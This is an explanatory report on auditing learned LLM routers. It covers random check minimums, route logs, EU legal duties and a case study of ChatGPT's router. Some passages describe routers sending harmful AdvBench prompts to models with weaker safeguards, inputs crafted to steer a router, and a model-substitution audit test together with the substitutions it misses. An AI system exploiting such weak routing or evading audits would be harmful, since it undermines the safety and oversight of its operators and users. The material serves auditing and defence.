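Checks can raise accuracy now by repairing answers that are probably wrong. They can also discover failures that nobody expected, so that engineers can fix the cause. A policy that is good at catching probable errors may be bad at discovering unexpected failures, because it moves checks away from outputs that look safe.

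Suppose checks show that summaries of delivery notes are almost always right, and a learned policy stops checking them. The system then also stops collecting evidence about them. If a supplier changes its form and the model starts to misread quantities, the log will contain no faults, just as it would if the summaries were still correct.

Studies of learned checking avoid this problem because their designers know the right answers and run every level of checking on the training questions. Once deployed, BudgetVerify would run only the level its router chose, so the operator wouldn't learn what the other levels would have found. A live service also usually has no known right answer, so a check produces a second opinion that may also be wrong.

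Reweighting the logs can't help with outputs that the policy never checks, so the operator needs to check some outputs chosen independently of the policy.

### A random minimum and its price

One solution is to include random checks of every class of output in the hand-written minimum, which the learned policy can't reduce. Suppose 1% of 1,000 daily delivery summaries are now faulty, and checking a faulty summary always reveals the fault. Checking 2% at random means 20 checks a day, each with a 1% chance of finding a fault, so the first discovery takes 100 checks on average, or about five days.

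The table shows what other rates would achieve, assuming that a person paid $30 an hour spends five minutes on each check:

| Share checked | Average days to first discovery | Faulty outputs by then | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20 | about 200 | $12.50 |
| 2% | 5 | about 50 | $50 |
| 10% | 1 | about 10 | $250 |
| 100% | 0.1 | about 1 | $2,500 |

These are averages, and the actual wait can be much longer. At 2%, there is a 37% chance of finding no fault in the first five days, and it takes about 15 days to have a 95% chance of finding one. If the checks catch only half the faults they look at, the average wait doubles to ten days. If the checker shares the model's misreading, it will never find the fault, so people or a very different model should do at least some of the random checks.

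A policy that maximises accuracy minus cost would probably cut these checks. At 2%, the operator spends $250 for each fault caught, which is more than the check saves on that request if a faulty summary does $100 of damage. But the first discovery may let an engineer repair the cause and prevent ten faults a day, saving $1,000 a day. The utility of a single request leaves out that benefit, so the minimum amount of checking has to come from outside the learned policy or from a reward that includes the value of information.

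Checking a fixed percentage of outputs works badly for rare classes. If a class has ten outputs a day, checking 2% means one check every five days, and a 1% fault rate would go unnoticed for 500 days on average. Setting a minimum number of checks per class solves this, but the cost grows with the number of classes. Fifty classes with 20 checks each need 1,000 checks a day, or $2,500 at the same wage. Most operators would have to group similar classes or accept finding faults more slowly where they do little harm.

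Random checks can also improve the learned policy by supplying the error rates it needs. Krishnamaneni and Kurni recommend sampling cases across all vote margins, using labels the team trusts, and testing on separate cases whether the estimates lead to better checks. The sample need not be large. If unanimous verdicts were wrong 24% of the time, a sample of 100 of them would usually give an estimate within about 8 points of the true rate, normally enough to distinguish it from 10%.

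Clean results can justify a lower minimum for a while. If 600 random checks, a month's worth at 20 a day, find no faults, the true fault rate is probably below 0.5%. That estimate applies only to the model and the kind of traffic the team sampled. When a provider updates the model or a supplier changes its form, the team has to restart the count.

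## Can a learned route be audited, and who answers for it?

When a check finds a faulty output, someone has to work out how the system produced it. If a bank's assistant quotes a customer the wrong fee for repaying a mortgage early, an investigator will want to know which models and checks handled the request, why the router chose them, whether the same request would take the same route tomorrow, and who is responsible. These questions need different evidence. The name of the model that answered doesn't explain why the router chose it, and a route can be perfectly repeatable even if nobody is responsible for it.

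### What a route log has to hold

| Question | What the log must hold |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Each model and its version, the inputs and outputs of each step, the checks run and their results, the checks skipped, and any outside effect, such as an order number |
| Why this route? | The version of the router or rules, the eligible options, the reason for each exclusion, every option's score, and the thresholds and λ in force |
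| Would it happen again? | The probability of each choice, the random seed, the models' settings, and whatever else the router read, such as the remaining budget |
| Who is responsible? | Who approved this version of the policy, on whose authority the system acted, and who approved or overrode a step |

Investigators need a list of the options the router was allowed to choose, because a router that picked a cheap model may have had no alternative. The log also needs an entry for each skipped check. Otherwise, an output that nobody checked looks the same in the log as one that passed a check.

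Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, propose a similar minimum record for agents' actions that affect the outside world. They drew it from 24 sources and ran no experiments. In one example, an agent pauses for approval before buying something, and records the approval but not who gave it or what budget figures the agent had seen. Without those details, the company can't show that the purchase was fine, even if it was.

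Even a complete log may show only that the router chose the strong model because it predicted 0.81 for that model and 0.65 for the cheap one, not why it predicted 0.81. A hand-written rule that reads a learned score also leaves that score unexplained, even with the compiler-generated traces that Chen and colleagues describe. They also suggest putting a fingerprint of the previous entry into each new one, which would expose later tampering.

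### Ten thousand routes from five models

Testing each model separately misses faults that arise when one model uses another's output. In the Conductor study, for example, weak models' wrong answers misled the model that merged them. But a policy that can pick any of five models at each step, and either check the result or not, has ten options per step and 10,000 possible routes over four steps. Testing every route on 20 cases would take 200,000 runs.

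A team can learn a lot from testing far fewer routes than this. A well-chosen set of 100 can include every pair of options at any two steps, which is enough to expose faults that depend on two choices. It would miss some faults that depend on three or more. The team can also remove options. With two models and one compulsory check at the end, only 16 routes remain.

A hand-written policy can also allow 10,000 routes, because the number depends on the options and not on how the policy chooses among them. But people can read a short set of rules to see which routes are possible. Retraining a learned router may send traffic down a route that no request has taken before, so a cautious team would block untested routes with a fixed limit.

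### The least safe model in the pool

The models in a pool may differ in safety as well as in skill. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* tested routers that chose between GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral-7B. Most requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts, went to Mistral-7B, which had weaker safeguards. Both models are old, but the problem isn't specific to them. Training a router only on accuracy and price doesn't teach it to send dangerous requests to a model with stronger safeguards.

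A pool's average safety can therefore mislead. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests and another to 20%. If the router sends 10% of dangerous requests to the second model, the overall rate of harmful answers is 2.9%. If it sends 80%, the rate rises to 16.2%, although neither model has changed.

Operators could train the router on safety instead. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, tested this with published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests. They trained routers on some categories of request and tested them on others, counting an answer as harmful if either of two judge models did. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers:

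| Models in the pool | Router | Best single model, chosen on training categories | Best single model, chosen on the test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.3 | 23.0 | 18.7 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 16.2 | 6.5 |
| 44 | 8.2 | 11.3 | 0.0 |

The router appears to do worse than the last column and slightly better than the one before it. Only the second comparison is fair, because no operator can choose a model using answers to requests that haven't arrived yet. In that comparison, the median difference was still zero, and in most pools the router sent every test request to the single model the operator would have chosen without it.

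Hindsight lowered the single model's harm rate by 0.3 to 3 points when training and test requests came from the same categories, and by 4 to 11 points when the categories differed. A safety audit should therefore include kinds of requests absent from the training data.

The bottom row also shows that no single model was the safest in every test. In each of the five tests behind it, at least one model gave no harmful answers, but even the safest model overall gave harmful answers to 3.3% of the 393 requests. That model also refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model, so an audit has to count refusals too.

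People can also craft inputs to influence a router's choice, which makes the router part of the system that security teams have to test.

### Changes that leave the code untouched

Retraining a router can reroute thousands of requests without any change to the application's code. A customer of a commercial router may not know it has happened. According to Sakana AI's *Pricing*, customers who request "fugu" get the latest version of its basic orchestrator. The company plans to add "fugu-v1.0", which will keep the current configuration, on 1 December 2026. Fugu Ultra already has numbered versions. But the behaviour of a fixed version can still change, because providers may update the models it uses.

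A team that runs its own router can replay saved requests through the old and new versions and read the requests whose route changed. This takes little compute if the router decides before any model answers, because only the router has to run.

A deterministic router can still send the same question to different agents at different times. Zhou and Chan designed ORCH to be deterministic, with an optional rule that selects agents using running averages of their past performance. Suppose two agents have averages of 0.80 and 0.78, and each new result makes up a tenth of the updated average. One wrong answer, scored as zero, lowers the first agent's average to 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, so the next identical question goes to the second agent. An investigator can reproduce both choices only if the log contains the averages when each was made.

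### What Fugu reveals about its routes

Customers of a commercial orchestrator may get no route log. Sakana AI treats the models that Fugu selects, and the way it coordinates them, as proprietary information that is "not exposed by design". According to *Models*, part of Sakana AI's technical documentation, responses from Fugu Ultra include a count of the tokens used for orchestration, which customers pay for, but the documented usage fields don't name the models that ran. Fugu's chat interface accepts a random seed and a temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is, but ignores both, so customers can't use them to make an answer repeatable.

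In the basic version, they can exclude particular models from the pool, for instance to keep data away from a provider. The pools of Fugu Ultra and Fugu Max are fixed.

The bill may help a customer narrow down which model handled a request. Under the basic version's current prices, a request that one agent handles costs that model's standard rate. However, according to Sakana AI's FAQ, the rate depends on the most expensive model in the customer's pool, which would reveal less about the route. In either case, fixed prices will remove this clue from 5 January 2027.

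Customers also can't tell from the privacy policy which model providers receive their prompts. Sakana AI's *API Platform Privacy Policy* (2026) lists recipients of personal data only by category, such as providers of "underlying infrastructure". Under its *API Platform Terms of Service* (2026), the company disclaims responsibility for output from third-party services and has no duty to keep customers' inputs or outputs. The terms also forbid customers to enter personal information, or to analyse or reverse engineer the service, which might include trying to identify the models from outside.

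Sakana AI says on its product page that Fugu is not yet available in the EU or the European Economic Area while the company works to comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and other EU rules. The terms, in force since 28 September 2026, also exclude the UK and Switzerland.

Vendors have a commercial reason to keep routes secret, because a rival could use disclosed routes to train a copy of the router. But a vendor could keep routes confidential and still show the relevant records to an auditor after an incident. Sakana AI's terms mention audit logs that the company doesn't have to delete, but they don't describe what the logs contain.

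### Testing whether the named model answered

A customer who pays for a particular model may get a different one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution and notes that it is hard to detect from outside, especially if the provider mixes genuine and substitute answers at random. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposed a test that needs only one call to the provider per prompt. The test ranks each response among responses from a trusted copy of the model. If the provider serves the right model, the ranks should spread out evenly.

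*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses a complication. Honest providers run the same model with different settings, which can look like substitution. The test works like this:

1. The auditor sends the provider a set of prompts, such as 200, and collects one response to each.
2. A trusted copy of the named model calculates how surprising each response is. The score z is the response's surprise minus the expected surprise, divided by the standard deviation.
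3. The auditor finds the one temperature that brings the scores for the whole batch closest to zero overall. This removes most of the effect of honest differences in settings, which tend to shift all the scores together.
4. If too many responses still have a z above 3, the auditor flags the provider. The threshold comes from running the trusted copy under many legitimate settings.

The researchers tried this on 26 services that they had classified as honest based on documentation and a short test. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They then simulated providers that answered 10% of requests with a substitute. With 200 requests, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for less than 16 cents in provider charges.

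A clean test result doesn't prove that a provider is honest. Under ordinary user settings, where the provider's defaults apply and responses are longer, the test almost always missed one substitute, the previous release of the named model served from its developer's own platform. The test never caught it when it supplied 10% of the answers, and caught it 7% of the time when it supplied 25%. With fixed settings and short responses, those rates were 42% and 78%. When the same release came from another host and supplied 10% of the answers, the test caught it 69% of the time under ordinary settings.

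The test also requires a copy of the named model, which rules out models whose developers keep the weights private. It can't check Fugu either, because Fugu doesn't claim to be any one model. Customers of a service that openly mixes models have to rely on the vendor's log.

### Inspecting the cases behind a choice

Some learned routers give an auditor more to inspect than a score. A nearest-neighbour router can log the stored requests it used and each model's grades on them. In the bank example, an investigator might find that the router chose the cheap model because it had answered four of five similar questions correctly. She might then read those questions and notice that all five were about late-payment fees and none about early repayment. The bank could then add graded questions about early repayment.

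This shows the evidence for the choice, but not why the embedding placed those five questions closest. The stored requests may also contain other customers' data, so the bank would have to restrict who can read them.

Hand-written rules aren't always easier to understand than learned ones. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have 1,048,576 possible combinations. If several teams have written 300 rules over the years, an engineer can find the rule that applied to a request but may not be able to predict what deleting it would do. A small decision tree fitted to data may be easier to follow. The size and form of a policy can matter more for an audit than whether people or an algorithm set its thresholds.

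### Estimating what another policy would have earned

An auditor may also want to know whether a different policy would have done better. If the old policy made some choices at random and logged the probabilities, the auditor can estimate this without running the new policy. The method is *inverse propensity weighting*, the same correction for rare choices that helps routers learn from old logs:

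estimated value = (1/n) × sum of [π(a | x) / p] × r

For each of n logged requests x, a is the option the old policy chose, p is the old policy's probability of choosing a, and r is the reward. π(a | x) is the new policy's probability of choosing a.

Suppose the old policy sent a tenth of easy requests and half of hard ones to the strong model, at random within each group:

| Requests | Model | p | Number sent | Right |
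|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Cheap | 0.9 | 90 | 81 |
| Easy | Strong | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Hard | Cheap | 0.5 | 50 | 20 |
| Hard | Strong | 0.5 | 50 | 40 |

In the raw log, the strong model was right on 50 of 60 requests, or 83%, and the cheap one on 101 of 140, or 72%. This comparison is unfair to the strong model, which got most of its requests from the hard group. If each right answer earns 1, the formula gives these estimates for three new policies:

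- Always strong: (10 / 0.1 + 40 / 0.5) / 200 = 90%
- Always cheap: (81 / 0.9 + 20 / 0.5) / 200 = 65%
- Cheap for easy requests, strong for hard ones: (81 / 0.9 + 40 / 0.5) / 200 = 85%

The true gap between the models is about 25 points, not 11. The last policy gives up 5 points of accuracy to use the cheap model on half of the requests.

The estimates become unreliable when p is small. If the strong model had got 9 of its 10 easy requests right instead of all 10, the estimate for "always strong" would fall from 90% to 85%. Whole routes are much harder to evaluate than single choices. If a policy chose uniformly at random among 10,000 routes, its log of 100,000 tasks would contain only about ten where it took the route a new policy would choose.

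If a router always picks the highest-scoring option, its logs can't be reweighted to estimate how other choices would have performed, so the operator has to randomise a small share of its choices. The operator should randomise only among permitted options and log the seed so that an investigator can replay the choice. Hand-written policies can be randomised and logged in the same way.

### What the law requires

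The legal duties depend on how an organisation uses the whole system, and no article discussed here mentions routers. Under the EU AI Act, the strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The *provider* develops such a system or puts its name on it, and the *deployer* uses it. The GDPR applies to the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data.

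| Provision | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically, to help people spot risks and major changes and monitor its operation |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, override its output and stop it |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
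| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | On request, explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision to a person whom it seriously and adversely affects |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Controller | Avoid solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless an exception applies |

Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to get human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

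Article 22 has applied since May 2018, but most of the high-risk duties have not started. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The right to an explanation in Article 86 is in a separate chapter, but it depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

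Neither Article 86 of the AI Act nor Article 22 of the GDPR requires verifiable evidence of every automated decision, although Chen and colleagues write that they do. Article 86 gives certain people a right to an explanation, and Article 22 restricts certain decisions. The AI Act's logging duties are in Articles 12 and 26 and cover only high-risk systems. The GDPR separately requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance, which is a good reason to keep records but not a duty to log every automated decision.

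Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't explicitly require the log to name the model that answered, but in a high-risk system with several models, it would be hard to detect risks or major changes without that information. Article 86 concerns the decision about the person, so a bank that refuses a loan would have to explain the main elements of the refusal, and a router's scores wouldn't be enough.

Routing can also determine whether Article 22 applies. If a learned policy sends some loan applications to a human reviewer and leaves the rest to a model, it determines which applicants get a solely automated decision. A decision may still count as solely automated if the reviewer merely confirms the model's output. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The route log should therefore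 record whether a person reviewed the case and had the power to change the result.

### Who answers for the route

A company can't avoid these duties by buying its router. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modifies one, takes on the provider's duties. A provider must also have a written agreement with its component suppliers covering the information and technical access it needs to comply, though many free and open-source components are exempt. A vendor that won't disclose its routes would find it hard to meet such an agreement for a high-risk system.

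Retraining can require a new assessment of the system if it counts as a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment. The provider of a learned router should therefore state in advance which models may be added to the pool and how far retraining may change the routes.

Within a company, no one writes a learned router's individual choices as they would write a rule, but people select its training data, its reward and λ, and someone approves each release. That person needs the authority to restore the previous version, and the log should record their name. The bank in the mortgage example has to answer to its customer whichever kind of router it uses. If its vendor hides the routes, the bank may have to answer without being able to find out what went wrong.

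## What ChatGPT's router shows about the goal a router is trained for

Whoever chooses a router's reward also decides whose interests it serves. In a consumer product, the company makes that choice, and it affects millions of other people. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a learned router in August 2025 and withdrew it from users of its cheapest plans four months later. The company published some of the signals it trained the router on, so readers can compare them with the goals that may have led to the withdrawal.

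### A router in place of a menu

Before the router, subscribers had to choose among seven models with names like o4-mini-high and GPT-4.1-mini. Many found this difficult, according to Techzine's *OpenAI tests router that automatically selects ChatGPT model*. An OpenAI researcher argued in a since-deleted post that a router would keep people such as doctors from using a weak model by accident.

OpenAI released the router with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), a fast model answered most questions and a slower reasoning model answered the harder ones. The router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Users who reached their usage limits got smaller versions of both models.

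OpenAI said it continuously trained the router on signals that included:

- when users switched models
- how often users preferred a response
- measured correctness

When a user switches from the fast model to the reasoning model, it suggests that the router underestimated how hard the question was, while a switch the other way suggests that the answer wasn't worth the wait. But only people who can switch produce this signal, and at launch the model menu was for paying users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The router may therefore have used subscribers' switches to learn how long free users should wait. Preferences can also favour a wrong answer, as with RouteLLM's votes, and correctness can be measured only when someone can check the answer.

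OpenAI didn't publish the weight of each signal, and its list may be incomplete, so the router could also have taken cost into account. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the router's architecture among the details OpenAI didn't disclose. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* names the same three signals and repeats the launch post's plan to merge the models into one "in the near future".

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes a user revolt over the automatic routing. Frequent users also complained that the new chatbot had less personality, which even a perfect router couldn't have fixed. William Falcon of Lightning AI, an AI platform, told Fortune (2025) that the idea of combining several models dates from around 2018. He added that outsiders couldn't rule out that GPT-4 had also used a router.

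Within five days, OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and restored the older GPT-4o for paying users. OpenAI still expected most people to want Auto. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* described the change as a shift away from automatic routing.

### Conversations moved to another model

OpenAI then announced a second task for the router. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), it said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those where its system detected signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI explained that, in its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

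Later that month, users of GPT-4o noticed that some replies were coming from a different model, and many objected. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI was testing the system, that it switched models only temporarily and for single messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

OpenAI had announced the policy, but users had to ask whether it had affected a particular message. Turley described the trigger more broadly than the September post had, as conversations that touch on "sensitive and emotional topics". Someone who chose GPT-4o for its manner could be switched to another model while discussing a sad film. A label on each rerouted message would have addressed the complaint about secrecy, though it might have upset some people by implying that they seemed distressed.

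This part of the policy works like the hand-written minimum checks described earlier. People at OpenAI decided that safety should override the user's choice, and the software only had to detect when the rule applied.

Within weeks, on 3 October, OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, instead of the reasoning model if the user had selected Auto or a model that doesn't reason. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI said that the updated model performed as well as the reasoning model on such questions and that the change would provide help more quickly. It included no test results to support the claim of equal performance.

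### Free users lose the automatic switch

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its Free plan and low-cost Go plan to reasoning models. After that, they got GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could select "Thinking" from a menu.

OpenAI wrote that it made the change "to maximize choice". That is a weak explanation, because the change removed the automatic option and added no new one. OpenAI also wrote that users could "still" choose reasoning, which implies they already could. The change did let users control when they waited for an answer, which may be what OpenAI meant.

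The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarises other reasons that WIRED reported. An unnamed source said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that, according to user feedback, Free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. OpenAI kept the router for the more expensive Plus and Pro plans and said it might bring the router back for free users when the technology improved.

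The Decoder also points to cost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said shortly after launch that the router raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. It isn't clear whether these are shares of people or of requests. If they are shares of requests, and a reasoning answer costs ten times as much as a fast one, the average cost per request rose by about 50% among free users and 94% among Plus subscribers.

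By that estimate, OpenAI kept the router where it raised the cost of a request most. But Plus subscribers paid $20 a month, while Go users paid $5 and free users nothing. Gizmodo inferred that OpenAI wanted to save money and expected many free users not to notice. OpenAI hadn't answered Gizmodo's questions when the article appeared.

OpenAI's own statements are better evidence that waiting mattered. In September 2025, the company shortened the default thinking time for Plus subscribers after complaints about slow answers. It made further cuts in early 2026 and said it had observed that users preferred faster responses. These statements support part of the unnamed source's account, but they don't show that the router drove people away. They also don't rule out cost as a reason for the cuts, since shorter thinking saves money.

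The Decoder also reports that the December change stopped distressed users from being forwarded to specialised models. OpenAI justified this by citing better safety scores for GPT-5.2 Instant. But OpenAI says it had already replaced the reasoning models with GPT-5 Instant for these conversations in October, so the December change probably had little forwarding left to remove.

### What ChatGPT still switches

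Paying users kept the router for longer, but it gradually became less prominent. In March 2026, OpenAI moved Auto into a settings menu. In June, it let Plus and Pro users decide whether the "Instant" level should switch to "Medium" when a question needed more reasoning. By the end of October, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the arrangement was:

| Plan | Who decides on extra thinking |
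|---|---|
| Free and Go | The user, with a "Think" button |
| Plus and Pro | The user, with a slider on the web |
| Business | The user, or ChatGPT if a setting called "Higher intelligence" is on |
| Enterprise | The user, within limits set by administrators; some workspaces still have the older menu |

OpenAI rules out the "Higher intelligence" setting only for the web version of Plus and Pro, so it may survive in the mobile apps.

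Some switches remain automatic for other reasons. Paying users who reach a limit on thinking may get another model, and ChatGPT moves users on the $200 Pro plan from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 Thinking when they reach their weekly limit. In April 2026, OpenAI also introduced "Fast answers" on every plan. ChatGPT gives these quick replies to common factual questions when it has a high-confidence answer ready. They don't use the user's past chats, and users can turn them off. OpenAI's current help page on models doesn't mention rerouting for distress.

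OpenAI has partly carried out its plan to merge the models. For paying users, one model, GPT-6 Sol, now covers every level from Instant to Extra High, and only the Pro level uses a different one. Free and Go users also have a single model for both ordinary and "Think" answers, although OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about whether it is GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-6 Luna. Merging the models still leaves the choice of how long to think, which OpenAI has mostly handed to users.

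GPT-6 may also make the choice less important. It can start answering while it continues to think, so users have something to read during the wait.

### Five goals for the same question

A router for a chatbot could aim for good answers, speed, low cost, frequent visits or safety. Suppose a fast model and a reasoning model have these averages on difficult questions (the numbers are invented):

| Measure | Fast model | Reasoning model | Better |
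|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80% | 92% | Reasoning |
| Wait | 5 seconds | 2 minutes | Fast |
| Cost | 1 unit | 10 units | Fast |
| Users who return the next day | 61% | 60% | Fast |
| Harmful replies to people in distress | 2% | 1% | Reasoning |

If these averages held for every question, a correctly working router would always choose the reasoning model if it were trained only on correctness, and the fast model if it were trained only on return visits. Always choosing the fast model would give 12 more people in every 100 a wrong answer.

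Most operators would combine several goals, so they would have to decide how much of one to give up for another. Here the reasoning model is 12 percentage points more accurate but takes 115 seconds longer, so it is the better choice only if avoiding a minute of waiting is worth less than about 6 points of accuracy. A user might accept that tradeoff when preparing a tax return, but probably not when settling a bet.

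None of the three signals that OpenAI named directly measures cost or return visits. If WIRED's source is right, the router may have learned roughly what OpenAI trained it to do and still failed on a measure that mattered more to the company. But it may also have been a poor router that sent too many easy questions to the slow model. Outsiders would see more reasoning and longer waits in either case.

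The public evidence doesn't show which of these explanations is right. The claim about daily users comes from one anonymous person and includes no figure for the drop. OpenAI changed its models, their personality and the usage limits along with the routing in August, and it released GPT-5.2 on the day it withdrew the router from free users, so even a clear change in visits on either date could have had another cause. Nobody has published a comparison of how accurately ChatGPT answered free users with and without the router, so the withdrawal doesn't show that the fixed default gave them better answers. It is even weaker evidence about routers trained on other signals or for other users.

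ChatGPT's users pay a flat fee or nothing, so OpenAI pays for the extra reasoning while the user suffers from a wrong answer. In the utility formula, the user's λ for money is zero and OpenAI's is above zero. Many routing systems don't have this split. A company that routes its own programmers' requests, for example, pays for the models and also suffers from the mistakes, so it has more reason to balance the two.

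Advertising gives OpenAI another goal to consider. In February 2026, it began testing ads on the Free and Go plans in the US, which gives it a reason to value frequent visits from people who pay little or nothing. OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, but this leaves open how long the model should think before it answers.

### The goal in a default

The rule that replaced the router for free users also reflects a goal. It gives them the fast model unless they ask for more reasoning, which favours speed and low cost over accuracy on hard questions. Most of them will probably stay with the default, since by Altman's figures under 1% of free users' activity involved reasoning models before the router.

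However, anyone can read this rule and object to it, as Gizmodo and The Decoder did within days or weeks. OpenAI could have achieved much the same result by keeping the router and giving more weight to waiting time or cost. Free users would still have had "automatic" switching, but the router would rarely have chosen the reasoning model, and outsiders would have struggled to prove that anything had changed. An auditor could detect the change from a route log, but ChatGPT's users don't have one.

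Changes to hand-set defaults can be hidden from users too. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time behind two settings, "Standard" and "Light", and accidentally reduced "Extended" as well. People who had chosen Extended got less thinking under the same label until OpenAI restored the old level 25 days later. To make the goal of such a default visible, a company would have to publish the thinking time behind each label and announce every change.
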